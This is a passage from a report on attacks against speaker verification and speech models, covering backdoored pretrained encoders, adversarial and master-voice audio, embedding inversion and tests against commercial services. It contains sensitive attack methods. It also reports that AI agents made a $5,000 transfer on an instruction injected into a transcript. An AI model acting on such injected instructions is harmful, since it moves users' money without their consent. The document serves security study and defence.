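The attack also worked on the 12-layer WavLM, where the siren raised the word error rate to 98.7% and cut speaker identification accuracy from 70.2% to 3.1%. Yun and colleagues then played speech and the siren from two loudspeakers, each a metre from a laptop. The tampered HuBERT got 82.7% of words wrong, compared with 24.8% for the original. They ran the loudspeaker test only for speech recognition.

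A real siren could set off the backdoor by accident and expose the tampering, so the team tried a beep followed by a bark instead. This trigger raised the word error rate to 81.9%, while the same sounds in the opposite order left it at 12.5%.

### The earlier attack on text models

FAB resembles an attack on text models described in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021). Both train a general model to produce a fixed vector whenever a trigger is present, which in the text attack is a word or a few letters. To preserve normal behaviour, the text attack keeps the model's other outputs close to those of a clean copy, whereas FAB repeats the original kind of training.

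Yun and colleagues adapted the text attack to HuBERT and searched for the settings that best balanced damage against normal accuracy. The adapted attack had a word error rate of 59.4% with the trigger and 14.2% without it, compared with 98.4% and 11.4% for FAB. They leave the question of why FAB did better to future work. They made this comparison only for speech recognition, so it may not hold for speaker verification.

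### Loss of service or impersonation?

FAB is designed to make a system fail, while MasterKey and the click triggers of Fortier and colleagues are designed to get a recording accepted as someone else's voice, which is a different threat to a bank.

An equal error rate of 31.3% doesn't show which mistakes a bank would make at its existing threshold. If a customer enrolled in a quiet room and a siren sounded at login, the embedding would move away from the customer's template, and the bank would probably reject them. An attacker might benefit if the bank then fell back on a weaker check, such as security questions. A known fraudster could also play the siren to avoid a match with a watchlist, much like the "ghost" in the earlier experiment.

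If the siren played both when the customer enrolled and when a stranger tried to log in, the system might accept the stranger, because the customer's template and the stranger's embedding would both have moved towards the same point. Yun and colleagues report only equal error rates for speaker verification, so it is unknown how often this would happen. To exploit it, an attacker would have to be near the customer during enrolment, as in the ultrasound attack.

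It would be difficult to target a chosen customer with FAB. The attacker controls layer 4's output, but the final embedding also depends on the speaker network, which the service trains later. Two services that train separate speaker networks on the same tampered model would probably place the siren recordings at unrelated points in their embedding spaces. The loss of service would affect both services, but a chance match with a particular customer at one might not occur at the other.

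Shen and colleagues also couldn't know which label a fixed vector would produce in someone else's classifier, so they planted eight triggers, each with a different vector. On two tasks with four labels, the triggers reached 90% to 95% of the labels on average, but on a task with nine labels they reached only 68%. A bank may have thousands of customers, so a handful of triggers would probably match only some of them.

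### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

Yun and colleagues write that FAB survives fine-tuning, but for speaker verification this means only that it survives the training of a new speaker network. They followed SUPERB's recipes for every task except speech recognition, and those recipes keep the general model frozen. The 31.3% figure therefore applies to a service that uses the downloaded model unchanged.

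Speech recognition is a harder test of whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the standard HuBERT recipe also trains the general model. The backdoor did survive ordinary fine-tuning, since the 98.4% word error rate was measured after 25,000 updates on 10 hours of transcribed speech.

The backdoor did not survive much longer training. The team increased the number of updates to 80,000 and used four times as much speech in each, so training took about 13 times as long. When the model was trained this way on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, its word error rate with the siren fell below 20%, not far above the original model's 14.4%. Planting the backdoor with 200 hours of speech instead of about 100 restored some of the effect, but mainly against developers with 60 hours or less. The team also tried pruning the model and filtering its input, but neither removed the backdoor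 without harming normal accuracy.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, came to a different conclusion about their own attack, in which the trigger is a particular person's natural voice. They tested it on speech recognisers and on language models that accept audio. First they trained the model to tell speakers apart as well as transcribe them, with the loss

L = L_transcription + 0.3 × L_speaker

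The researchers then relabelled recordings of the target person with a phrase of the attacker's choice and mixed in correctly labelled speech from other people. Two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough for the attack to work. The medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then transcribed 90.2% of the main target's new recordings as the attacker's phrase, compared with 1.7% of other people's. For four other targets, the success rate was 50% to 68%.

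Speaker verification would not stop this attack, because the right person is speaking, but the attack does not help anyone impersonate a customer. In one experiment, the tampered model altered the target's transcript to include an instruction to transfer $5,000. AI agents that received such a transcript made the transfer in 48% to 95% of cases, depending on the agent and the speech model.

The team then fine-tuned the tampered models on clean speech. The table gives the attack success rate for two target speakers:

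| Clean speech used for fine-tuning | Whisper, first target | Whisper, second target | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, first target | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli, political speeches | 2.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb without the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb with the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Krčo and colleagues' backdoor did not survive clean fine-tuning on Whisper. They list this failure as their attack's most important limitation, but on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio directly, the outcome depended on the target and the clean data. Fine-tuning on VoxCeleb speech without the target's voice removed nearly all of the backdoor for the first target but left more than half of it for the second. Only data that included the target's own voice removed it for both, and a developer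 who didn't know whom the attacker had targeted could not be sure of including that voice.

### Where in a system a backdoor persists

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, studied what happens when a poisoned component passes its output to clean ones. Their system consisted of a WavLM encoder, a small connector network, and a language model that answered questions about the recording. The trigger was a typewriter click. When they poisoned the whole system, the click produced the attacker's chosen sentence in 99.2% of transcriptions and the chosen emotion, anger, in 93.7% of emotion tests. Attacks on the speaker's apparent gender and age succeeded about 94% of the time.

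They then froze the poisoned encoder and trained the connector and the language model's adapters on clean data. This setup resembles a service downloading a tampered general model and training its own speaker network on top. The transcription attack's success rate fell to zero, and the gender and age attacks also failed. Only the emotion attack still worked, succeeding in 63.5% of cases.

To find where the effect disappeared, the researchers compared embeddings of the same recordings with and without the click. For the transcription attack, the average cosine similarity was 0.62 after the encoder, so the click still changed the encoder's output considerably. The embeddings were almost identical after the cleanly trained connector. For the emotion attack, the cosine similarity after the connector was 0.93, so part of the change remained.

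Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training removes a backdoor when the attacker's answer clearly conflicts with the right one. A false transcript is plainly wrong, but a false emotion label may not be, since a recording might reasonably sound either angry or afraid. The connector may also have learned to use the features that help with clean speech, without using the direction in which the click moves the embedding.

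When the researchers instead poisoned only the encoder and kept a clean connector and language model frozen, the transcription attack succeeded 95.9% of the time. The encoder can therefore carry the whole backdoor, but only if the later components turn its altered output into the attacker's answer. Components that a developer trains from scratch may not do this.

### Why the results differ

FAB still worked with newly trained networks, whereas most of Fortier and colleagues' attacks failed. The attacks' goals probably explain much of the difference. An attacker who wants the system to output a particular sentence needs the later network to map the trigger to that sentence. FAB only has to remove information, which a later network can't recover. A service that trains its own speaker network on a frozen general model is therefore more likely to suffer loss of service than impersonation.

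The goal can't be the whole explanation, because some attacks with a chosen target also survive fine-tuning, such as the group-delay trigger of Xiong and colleagues. On VoxCeleb1, clean fine-tuning raised the model's normal accuracy, so it changed the weights usefully without affecting the backdoor. However, that fine-tuning reused recordings from the original training data, whereas Krčo and colleagues, at least in the VoxPopuli test, fine-tuned on a different kind of speech from the one used to plant their backdoor.

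The type of trigger may matter too. Clean speech normally contains no sirens or artificial delays, so training on it doesn't correct the model's response to them. But a person's voice is much closer to the voices in any clean dataset. One of the speaker-activated backdoors also responded to 10.9% of recordings from the people who sounded most like the target, so training on similar voices could plausibly weaken it. The difference between Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni suggests that the model matters as well. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so they can't show how much each contributes.

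The most useful missing experiment for speaker verification would apply FAB to a general model and then follow Chen and colleagues' recipe, which trains the model and the ECAPA-TDNN together for the last five passes. VoxCeleb2 alone has more than a million recordings, far more speech than the 80 hours that weakened FAB in speech recognition. The recipe also adds background noise to many recordings. If that noise included sirens or barking dogs, the training would teach the model to preserve the speaker's identity despite those sounds. FAB might therefore do little harm to a service that followed this recipe. If a service kept the original weights and trained only a small addition, such as LoRA, the results would probably be closer to those for a frozen model.

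## Laboratory tests of audio crafted on one encoder and played to others

An attacker can also use an unmodified public encoder as a surrogate model for crafting a recording. If the service runs a different encoder, the attack depends on transfer, meaning that the recording has to work on that encoder too. The difference between the success rates on the same encoder and on different ones measures how much risk comes from sharing the encoder.

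### Fitting a recording to a known encoder

Suppose the attacker has a stranger's recording x and an embedding t of the victim's voice. The public encoder gives the recording a score of cos(f(x), t). A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second, and the attacker can compute how the score responds to a small change in each number. These responses form the gradient, g. If no number may change by more than ε, the best small change adds ε where the gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. The score then rises by about

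ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Each term is tiny, but four seconds of audio contain 64,000 of them. If the gradient's average size is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the rise is 64,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.64, which would take a stranger's score from 0.10 to 0.74. The estimate is accurate only for very small changes, so attackers take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

*Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (Yao, Luo and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes impersonation, which raises the score against someone else's template, from evasion, which lowers the score against the speaker's own. Evasion should be easier because the embedding can move in any direction away from the template.

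### Why the recording may work on another encoder

A second encoder has its own gradient. If the signs of the two gradients match for a share p of the numbers, and their sizes are similar and unrelated to whether the signs match, the second encoder's score rises 2p − 1 times as much as the first's. The attack transfers fully at p = 1 and has no effect on the second encoder at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6, the rise of 0.64 shrinks to about 0.13, and the stranger's score reaches 0.23.

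Encoders trained to separate the same speakers with similar losses may rely on the same features of speech, which would raise p. *SoK* (2020), an overview of attacks on speech systems, mentions a related hypothesis, that the regions of possible inputs where different models make errors are so large that they overlap. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) found that transfer became harder as the two systems differed more, and that a difference in training data alone reduced transfer.

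Audio crafted on one encoder can fail on another because encoders rely on different frequency bands. The audio can also overfit to the encoder it was crafted on, which *QFA2SR* (2023) compares to a model overfitting to its training data. Yao and colleagues reduced this overfitting by varying the energy in different frequency bands while they crafted the audio. Their best success rate for impersonating a chosen speaker on an unseen model was 70.5%.

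### Four encoders trained on the same speech

The clearest comparison comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*. They trained four encoders on VoxCeleb2 with the same toolkit and crafted recordings to impersonate particular speakers, using 4,368 pairs of different speakers. The table gives attack success rates when they fed the audio directly to each encoder:

| Crafted on | Tested on RawNet3 | Tested on ECAPA-TDNN | Tested on ResNet | Tested on x-vector |
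|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 98.9% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 14.1% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 54.9% | 100% | 43.5% | 62.5% |
| ResNet | 25.1% | 38.0% | 100% | 46.7% |
| x-vector | 34.2% | 49.1% | 38.4% | 100% |
| The three encoders not tested | 86.0% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

The average success rate was 99.7% when the crafting and target encoders were the same and 35.5% when they differed. Crafting each recording against three encoders at once raised the average on the unseen fourth to 72.6%, and these recordings still worked every time on the three encoders used to make them.

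Audio crafted on RawNet3 transferred worst. The team used the same number of steps for every encoder, and RawNet3 needed more, so these recordings probably only just passed the threshold. The loudspeaker tests support this explanation. When the team played the recordings to a phone 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio, those crafted on RawNet3 worked on RawNet3 only 17% to 32% of the time, while those crafted on each of the other three encoders still worked on that same encoder at least 98.7% of the time. Recordings crafted on three encoders worked on the unseen fourth in 46% to 84% of cases, depending on the encoder and equipment.

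These attackers crafted each recording against the victim's enrolment recording, which a real attacker might not have. A real attacker would more likely have some other recording of the victim, but this may make little difference if the target system uses the same encoder. With SpeechBrain's encoder, a single recording of a person typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.73 with a template made from three others. If the crafted audio reached 0.9 with the attacker's sample, and the remaining differences were unrelated, it would score about 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 with the template, which still exceeds all of Hwang and colleagues' thresholds.

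### Transfer that is stronger in one direction

Adversarial audio may transfer much better from one encoder to another than in the reverse direction. Nakamura, Takahashi and Nakashika reported an example in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Speaker Embedding Models for Voice Privacy Protection*, presented at the 2025 APSIPA conference. To protect privacy, they altered 100 recordings from ten speakers to make the speakers harder to identify. Audio crafted on x-vector cut ECAPA-TDNN's identification accuracy from 99% to 32%, but audio crafted on ECAPA-TDNN cut x-vector's accuracy only from 98% to 75%.

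They suggest that x-vector's larger embedding (512 numbers, compared with 192) represents voices more generally, and that its simpler design responds to basic speech patterns that more complex encoders must also process. An attack on ECAPA-TDNN, by contrast, may exploit specialised components that x-vector lacks.

Part of the difference may instead come from stronger noise, because the alterations crafted on x-vector degraded the measured audio quality more, even though both sets had the same limit on each change. The asymmetry is also much smaller in the equal error rates. ECAPA-TDNN's rose from 6.4% to 18.8% in one direction, and x-vector's rose from 12.7% to 24.6% in the other, an increase of about 12 percentage points each time.

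In Wang and colleagues' impersonation tests, attacks transferred better in the opposite direction. Audio crafted on ECAPA-TDNN succeeded against x-vector 62.5% of the time, compared with 49.1% in the reverse direction. A developer therefore can't assume that either design is generally the better surrogate, and testing in only one direction could make a service look safer than it is.

### Master voices

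A master voice, built to match many people, requires no recording of the victim. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022) names its method after dictionary attacks on passwords, which try the most likely guesses first.

They started with an ordinary recording, called the seed, and a collection of recordings from 1,000 people. They then altered the seed to raise its average similarity to the recordings of one gender. For embeddings e₁ to eₙ of length 1, the average cosine of a unit vector v with all of them is

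(v · e₁ + … + v · eₙ) / n = v · ē

where ē is the average embedding. This is highest when v points in the same direction as ē, so the method moves the seed towards the centre of the group, much like the design of the MasterKey trigger. It doesn't use the service's threshold.

The team tested the master voices on 1,000 other people, each enrolled with ten recordings. The best-known figures come from the VGGVox encoder, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average, a master voice matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for the unaltered seeds. The team had crafted the audio on the same VGGVox weights, so this test covered new people but not a new encoder.

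Women were more vulnerable throughout, and the team could not establish why. One possible reason comes from Stan's measurements, in which SpeechBrain's encoder rated women as more similar to one another than speakers in general were. If VGGVox does the same, a single embedding can be close to those of more women.

The team then tried the recordings on other encoders, at a slightly looser threshold. The table shows the share of women matched:

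| Crafted on | Tested on ResNet 50 | Tested on Thin ResNet | Tested on VGGVox | Tested on x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | 35.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Thin ResNet | 3.2% | 68.6% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| VGGVox | 2.7% | 5.5% | 89.6% | 4.7% |
| x-vector | 5.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 73.3% |
| Unaltered seeds | 2.5% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The average was 66.8% on the encoder used to craft the recordings and 5.0% on the others, slightly above the 3.8% for unaltered seeds. The team had trained all four encoders on the same 5,205 speakers, so shared training data was not enough to make these recordings transfer.

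Wang and colleagues' targeted recordings transferred much better than the master voices, perhaps because a recording aimed at one person can score far above the threshold on the surrogate, so it can lose some similarity on another encoder and still pass. A master voice has to stay close to many people's voices at once, which limits its score with each of them. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also used different encoders, thresholds and amounts of alteration.

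Marras and colleagues improved transfer by changing the voice instead of adding noise. They used a speech synthesiser that takes text and a speaker embedding, and searched for the embedding whose synthetic voice best matched the group according to VGGVox. On LibriSpeech, the resulting voices matched 38.5% of women on VGGVox, 29.9% on Thin ResNet, 19.0% on ResNet 50 and 12.9% on x-vector. The original voices had matched 4% to 8%. Voices optimised for x-vector on VoxCeleb transferred poorly, matching 72.5% of women on x-vector but only 5% to 8% on the other three encoders.

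Simulated playback through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone cut the altered recordings' match rate on VGGVox from 89.6% to 9.3%. When the team included the simulation in the crafting, the recordings matched 39.2% of women after simulated playback. The team did not test real loudspeakers.

These encoders were much weaker than current ones. With ten enrolment recordings and test clips of about 2.6 seconds, their equal error rates were 10.8% to 12.5%. At the threshold used for the 69% figure, VGGVox rejected 23% of genuine attempts. A master voice may be less effective against a better encoder, so the 69% can't be applied to a service that uses ECAPA-TDNN or a newer design.

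### Turning embeddings back into speech

The 50-query attack by Hwang and colleagues also needs no recording of the victim. The attacker uses the service's scores to estimate the victim's embedding, then turns the estimate into speech using an inverse model, which produces speech with a given embedding.

Earlier attempts at inversion had limited success. In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023), a classifier assigned the reconstructed samples to the right speakers, but the samples' embeddings were far from those of the speakers' real recordings. Such samples may be enough to fool a system that picks a speaker from a fixed list, but a service that checks one claimed identity requires the embeddings to match closely.

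Hwang and colleagues built their inverse model from YourTTS, an open speech synthesiser. VoxCeleb has no transcripts, so they made the synthesiser speak the same short text every time and trained it only to reproduce voices. Their training loss has two parts. The identity loss compares each real recording aᵢ with its synthetic version ãᵢ:

average of 1 − cos(f(aᵢ), f(ãᵢ))

The structure loss compares the similarities between pairs of recordings:

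average of |cos(f(aᵢ), f(aⱼ)) − cos(f(ãᵢ), f(ãⱼ))|

If two people's real recordings have a cosine of 0.2 and their synthetic versions have 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the structure loss, even if each synthetic voice is fairly close to its original. This trains the inverse model to preserve how similar the voices are to each other, as well as each individual voice.

To estimate the victim's embedding, the attacker submits 50 recordings of other people and collects the scores. The attacker's encoder differs from the service's, but both should score the same pairs of voices roughly similarly. Each score is therefore approximately the cosine between a recording's known embedding and the victim's unknown one, which gives one linear equation. For example, in three dimensions, if recordings with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 0.6 and 0.3, the first two coordinates of the victim's embedding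 are about 0.6 and 0.3, and the third is still uncertain.

The attacker's encoder produces 512 numbers, so 50 equations leave most of the embedding undetermined. For a randomly oriented vector, even perfect scores would give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true embedding is about √(50/512) = 0.31. Hwang and colleagues measured 0.30 to 0.32 for all five target encoders. To pass the lenient thresholds of 0.33 to 0.39, the synthetic speech has to be only slightly more similar than that. The researchers suggest that the inverse model corrects some of the error by turning unusual vectors into natural voices. The strict thresholds of 0.45 to 0.51 require a larger correction, which helps explain why the success rate falls sharply at those thresholds.

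### What happens when the target encoder differs

This attack's success rates all come from encoders other than the attacker's own. Four of the five targets shared no training data with the attacker's encoder. The 91.65% reported earlier was the highest of the five results, on a small ReDimNet at the lenient threshold. The lowest success rate at a strict threshold was 17%.

Training the inverse model to fit the attacker's encoder as closely as possible made the attack less successful elsewhere:

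| Inverse model | Cosine between original and reconstructed voice, attacker's encoder | Mean attack success rate on five other encoders, lenient thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified YourTTS | 0.40 | 9% |
| Identity loss only | 0.90 | 53% |
| Identity and structure losses | 0.84 | 77% |

Adding the structure loss reduced the match on the attacker's surrogate encoder but raised the success rate on every target, which indicates that audio crafted without this loss had overfit to the surrogate.

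The researchers also tried altering the waveform directly to match the estimated embedding, without an inverse model. This worked in 0.3% to 6.4% of cases on the four encoders with separate training data, but in 34.4% on TitaNet, whose training data overlapped with that of the attacker's encoder. They suggest that the overlap or a similar design explains the difference. The inverse model did not do better on TitaNet, where its 68% was below its average. As with master voices, a synthetic voice seems to depend less on the details of one encoder than added noise does.

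Language made some difference. With an inverse model trained on Chinese speech, the attack succeeded against two Chinese encoders in 71% and 88% of cases at lenient thresholds, but in only 4% and 17% at strict ones. With English tools and English speech, it succeeded against an encoder trained on Chinese in 60% of cases, but in only 0.06% at the strict threshold. That threshold also rejected 60% of genuine English attempts, so most services with English-speaking customers could not use it.

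Hwang and colleagues' reconstruction test suggests that if a template leaked from a service using the attacker's own encoder, speech synthesized from it would pass nearly every time. In the test, speech made from a known embedding had an average cosine of 0.84 with that embedding, compared with about 0.65 for two real recordings of the same person. The encoder's thresholds correspond to cosines of only 0.42 and 0.53. The synthetic speech would probably also pass at other services that ran the same frozen encoder. Hwang and colleagues did not run the 50-query attack on a service with the attacker's own encoder.

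### One perturbation for many image tasks

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested how widely a single attack works across systems that share an encoder, though they used images rather than audio. Their attacker has a public image encoder but doesn't know what tasks others will use it for. The attacker trains a small network to produce one pattern that can be added to any image. Training pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's. It also changes the image's fine texture, which strongly influences many image models.

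The team attacked encoders trained with 14 different methods and built classifiers on them for four image collections. Averaged over the collections, a faint pattern covering the whole image caused errors in 61% to 88% of cases, depending on the encoder. A visible patch covering 3% of the image caused errors in 78% to 95%. The team reports that the attack still worked well after users fine-tuned the whole encoder, which matches the results of the later targeted attack on image encoders.

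This supports the idea that separate voice authentication systems can inherit the same weakness, which an attacker can exploit without studying any of them. However, the attack only had to cause some error, so an equivalent audio attack would threaten loss of service, as FAB does, rather than impersonation.

### How much sharing the encoder adds

The speech experiments that tested both cases give very different answers:

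| Attack | Same weights | Different weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, crafted on one encoder | 99.7% | 35.5% | 64 points |
| Wang and colleagues, crafted on three encoders | 100% | 72.6% | 27 points |
| Marras and colleagues, altered recordings, women | 66.8% | 5.0% | 62 points |
| Marras and colleagues, synthetic voices optimised for VGGVox, women in LibriSpeech | 38.5% | 20.6% | 18 points |

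The survey by Kamel and colleagues treats results on a fully known model as an upper bound on an attack's effectiveness, because production systems rarely expose their internals. A service that uses a public encoder unchanged has already exposed the most important part of its system, so results measured on the same weights are more realistic for it than for a service with a private model. They are probably still too high, because the service has its own threshold and audio channel.

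None of these speech studies tested audio on a fine-tuned copy of the encoder used to craft it. The result would presumably fall between the two columns, but only the image experiments give any indication of how close it would be to the first.

An attacker doesn't need to know which public encoder a service uses. Wang and colleagues crafted recordings against three encoders at once, so an attacker could craft one recording against several popular public encoders and get the higher success rate of an exact match if the service uses any of them. Training a private encoder on VoxCeleb2 would prevent an exact match, but recordings crafted this way still succeeded on the unseen encoder in 62% to 86% of cases. A private encoder would be a much better defence against master voices made by altering recordings.

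A public encoder also helps attackers against services that don't run it. Hwang and colleagues first tried adjusting the waveform using only the target's scores, without a surrogate. This always succeeded, but took an average of 6,300 attempts at the lenient thresholds and 13,600 at the strict ones. Their search with the inverse model, which they had built from a different encoder, needed only about 300 and 800 attempts. A service that hides its scores and locks an account after a few failures would stop both searches, whichever encoder it uses.

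## What is known about deployed services

In the laboratory, an attacker who uses a public encoder to craft a recording has a large advantage if the target runs the same encoder unmodified. It is much harder to find out how many real services run an unmodified public encoder.

### Evidence of reuse

In early February 2025, SpeechBrain's page for its ECAPA-TDNN encoder on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, showed 1,193,125 downloads in the previous month and 94 Spaces, which are small applications that people run on the site. A Hugging Face listing from late April gave 1.83 million downloads. The encoder is clearly popular, but these figures don't measure how many authentication services use it.

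A download counter records file requests, but not who uses the files or for what. A company test server that fetches the encoder 100 times a day adds about 3,000 downloads a month, so 400 such servers would account for the whole February figure. That figure would not include a bank that saved one copy in 2021 and has used it for every call since.

Some people download the encoder for purposes other than voice authentication. For example, the developer moorlee used it to build *gender-voice-classifier-ecapa*, which classifies speakers by gender.

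The download count for SpeechBrain's encoder also excludes copies. Astrolabos' *ECAPA-TDNN speaker verification* repackages the encoder for a voice program with its weights unchanged. This is a documented case of a frozen encoder in another developer's software, but Hugging Face doesn't track the package's downloads. Another account hosts a copy of the encoder with its own counter, which showed four downloads in a month.

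Companies have little reason to announce that they use a public encoder. SpeechBrain's encoder has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and requires a notice only from those who distribute copies. A bank that ran the encoder on its own servers could comply without naming it to customers.

Public encoders may also replace commercial services that close. The speech-technology company Picovoice wrote *Azure AI Speaker Recognition Alternatives* for businesses that were losing access to Microsoft's speaker recognition service. The guide includes pyannote, which began as a research project on working out who spoke when, but it isn't evidence that any business switched to pyannote.

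The clearest sign that many call centres shared one system is the market share of a single supplier, Nuance. According to CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Microsoft held 80% to 90% of the market for call-centre voice biometrics when it acquired Nuance in 2022. If most of Nuance's customers ran the same encoder, a flaw in it could have affected most of the industry. Because the encoder was private, an outside attacker could not have downloaded it to study, but someone who tampered with it inside the company could have affected many banks at once.

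### Attacks crafted on public models

*QFA2SR* tested whether recordings crafted on public models would work on commercial services. Crafting the recordings involved no queries to the target, so query limits would not have stopped it. The attack used four surrogate models at once: an ECAPA-TDNN, two versions of x-vector with different scoring methods, and an older statistical model.

Adding up the losses of several models works badly for speaker recognition. A cosine score stays between −1 and 1, while some statistical scores have no limits, so the model with the largest numbers dominates the total. The team therefore rescaled each model's loss by its own running average and spread. At every step they also randomly distorted the audio or its features, for example by adding echo, changing the speed or blanking out some frequencies. A recording that still works after many such distortions depends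 less on the details of any one encoder.

In the main test, each service had ten enrolled speakers. It had to pick the most similar speaker and then decide whether the match was good enough. The attack succeeded only if the service accepted the recording as the chosen victim. The table compares the new attack with an ordinary one crafted on a single surrogate:

| Service | Ordinary attack, other recordings of the victim | New attack, other recordings of the victim | New attack, the victim's own enrolment recordings |
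|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 12.7% | 82.8% | 89.6% |
| iFlytek | 15.5% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| TalentedSoft | 6.5% | 27.4% | 40.1% |

The middle column shows the most realistic case, because an attacker is more likely to have a victim's social media videos than their enrolment recordings. Most of the improvement on Azure came from the random distortions. Better loss functions raised the success rate from 12.7% to 21.8%, using several surrogates then raised it to 34.2%, and the distortions raised it to 82.8%.

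Two services also offered verification with a fixed phrase. The attack succeeded 61.9% of the time on Azure and 66% of the time on the service of the Chinese retailer Jingdong. With up to four attempts, it succeeded 96% of the time on Jingdong. An older voice-cloning tool succeeded 10% of the time on Azure and 40% on Jingdong.

The researchers also played recordings to three voice assistants from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room with a running air conditioner. With six volunteers as victims, the attack worked 60% of the time on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's Tmall Genie. Void, which detects loudspeaker playback, caught 80.2% of recordings played through loudspeakers but also flagged 20.9% of genuine speech. Void caught only 11.0% of the attacks when the team fed it audio files directly.

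In a listening test, 76.7% of participants thought that the crafted recordings and the victims' recordings came from different people. A bank employee who knew the customer's voice might therefore object to such a call, but no employee is listening when an automated phone line handles it.

The team itself enrolled the speakers used in the commercial tests, and it reported the problem to all seven companies. iFlytek rated the problem a moderate risk and paid a 1,000-yuan reward, and TalentedSoft said it would plan a fix.

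### Trying to identify the encoder from outside

In *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to identify a service's feature extractor before attacking the service. They started with four candidates, including x-vector, d-vector and MFCC (a fixed formula that summarises the frequencies in speech).

For each of four candidate models, the researchers made 25 recordings that the model would confuse with the victim's voice, and sent all 100 to the service. They then sent ten more recordings in each of 20 rounds, favouring the models whose recordings had succeeded. After about 300 queries, one model usually stood out. They could then use it to make any number of recordings without contacting the service again.

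The table shows the results for verification, with ten attacks on each of two speech collections:

| Service | Best-matching candidate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | MFCC | 19 of 20 |
| Unisound | x-vector | 15 of 20 |
| iFlytek | d-vector | 17 of 20 |
| TalentedSoft | x-vector | 20 of 20 |

These results come closer than any others here to showing what commercial services run, but they don't identify a particular set of weights. The search can only choose among the four candidates, so it would still match a service with an unrelated private encoder to one of them. Ge and colleagues say success indicates an extractor that is identical "or at least similar". The Google match is even weaker evidence of a shared encoder, because MFCC is a formula with no trained weights, and many encoders can use it as input.

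A comparison with the earlier experiment also casts doubt on an exact match at TalentedSoft. In that experiment, 18 of 20 recordings crafted on x-vector succeeded when the service could pick an enrolled speaker or reject them all. In the same kind of task, the *QFA2SR* recordings succeeded only 27% to 40% of the time, although two of their four surrogates were x-vector models. The two experiments may have used different x-vector weights, or the service may have changed between them. X-vector is a design with many trained versions, so showing that a service resembles one version doesn't establish which one it uses.

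Ge and colleagues could not run the search on voice assistants, so they assumed the assistants used x-vector. Their recordings activated seven assistants in 147 of 210 trials from about 0.8 metres, with up to two attempts per trial. Samsung's Bixby (13 of 30) and OPPO's Breeno (15 of 30) were the most resistant. Ge and colleagues infer that these two use quite different extractors, but a stricter threshold or a different microphone could also explain the result.

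Microsoft refused the team's request to test Azure. According to Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, the company offered the service only for approved uses and to customers who worked directly with its account teams. That policy would hinder an attacker who needed 300 queries more than one who needed none before the final attempt. It also hindered independent testing.

### What a successful attack reveals about the encoder

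A successful attack shows that the public model and the service respond similarly to the crafted audio. It is weaker evidence that they have the same weights if the attack also often works on models with different weights.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 services run a particular public encoder, and an attacker tries one recording crafted on that encoder at each service. In laboratory tests by Wang and colleagues, such recordings worked nearly every time on systems with the same weights and 35.5% of the time on systems with different ones. At those rates, the attack would succeed at about 100 services that run the encoder and 320 that don't, so only about 24% of the successes would be at services that run it.

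Suppose the attacker crafts the recording on three encoders, and 100 of the 1,000 services run one of them. Recordings of this kind worked on an unseen encoder 72.6% of the time, so the attack would also succeed at about 650 of the other 900 services. Only 13% of all successes would then come from services that run one of the three encoders. A success is therefore weaker evidence of which encoder a service runs when attacks transfer better.

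Failed attacks can be more informative than successful ones, because a crafted recording almost always works on an encoder used to make it. TalentedSoft accepted 27% to 40% of the recordings in *QFA2SR*, but it should have accepted far more if it had run one of the paper's four surrogate encoders with ordinary settings. It probably ran a different encoder, although a high threshold or heavy audio processing could also explain the result.

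Ordinary speech would provide a better test of services that return a similarity score, as Unisound, iFlytek and TalentedSoft did. An investigator could enrol one recording, submit 100 others, and compare the service's scores with cosine similarities computed using a public encoder. If the service used the same frozen encoder with cosine scoring, the two sets of scores should rank the recordings in almost exactly the same order, whatever the service's threshold. An unrelated encoder would also give higher scores to broadly similar voices, but it would probably rank many of the close cases differently.

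### Adding a check for synthetic speech

Many banks are unlikely to rely on speaker verification alone. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner at the University of Waterloo considered a stricter arrangement, in which the caller repeats a random phrase and has to pass three tests. A speaker verifier compares the voice with the template, a spoofing check looks for signs of synthetic speech, and a speech recogniser confirms the words.

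The only commercial verifier in the experiment was Amazon Connect Voice ID, a call-centre product that had no spoofing check at the time. The researchers asked companies for access to commercial spoofing checks but got no reply, so they used 14 open-source ones. Their figures for the verifier and spoofing check together therefore describe a combination that Amazon did not sell.

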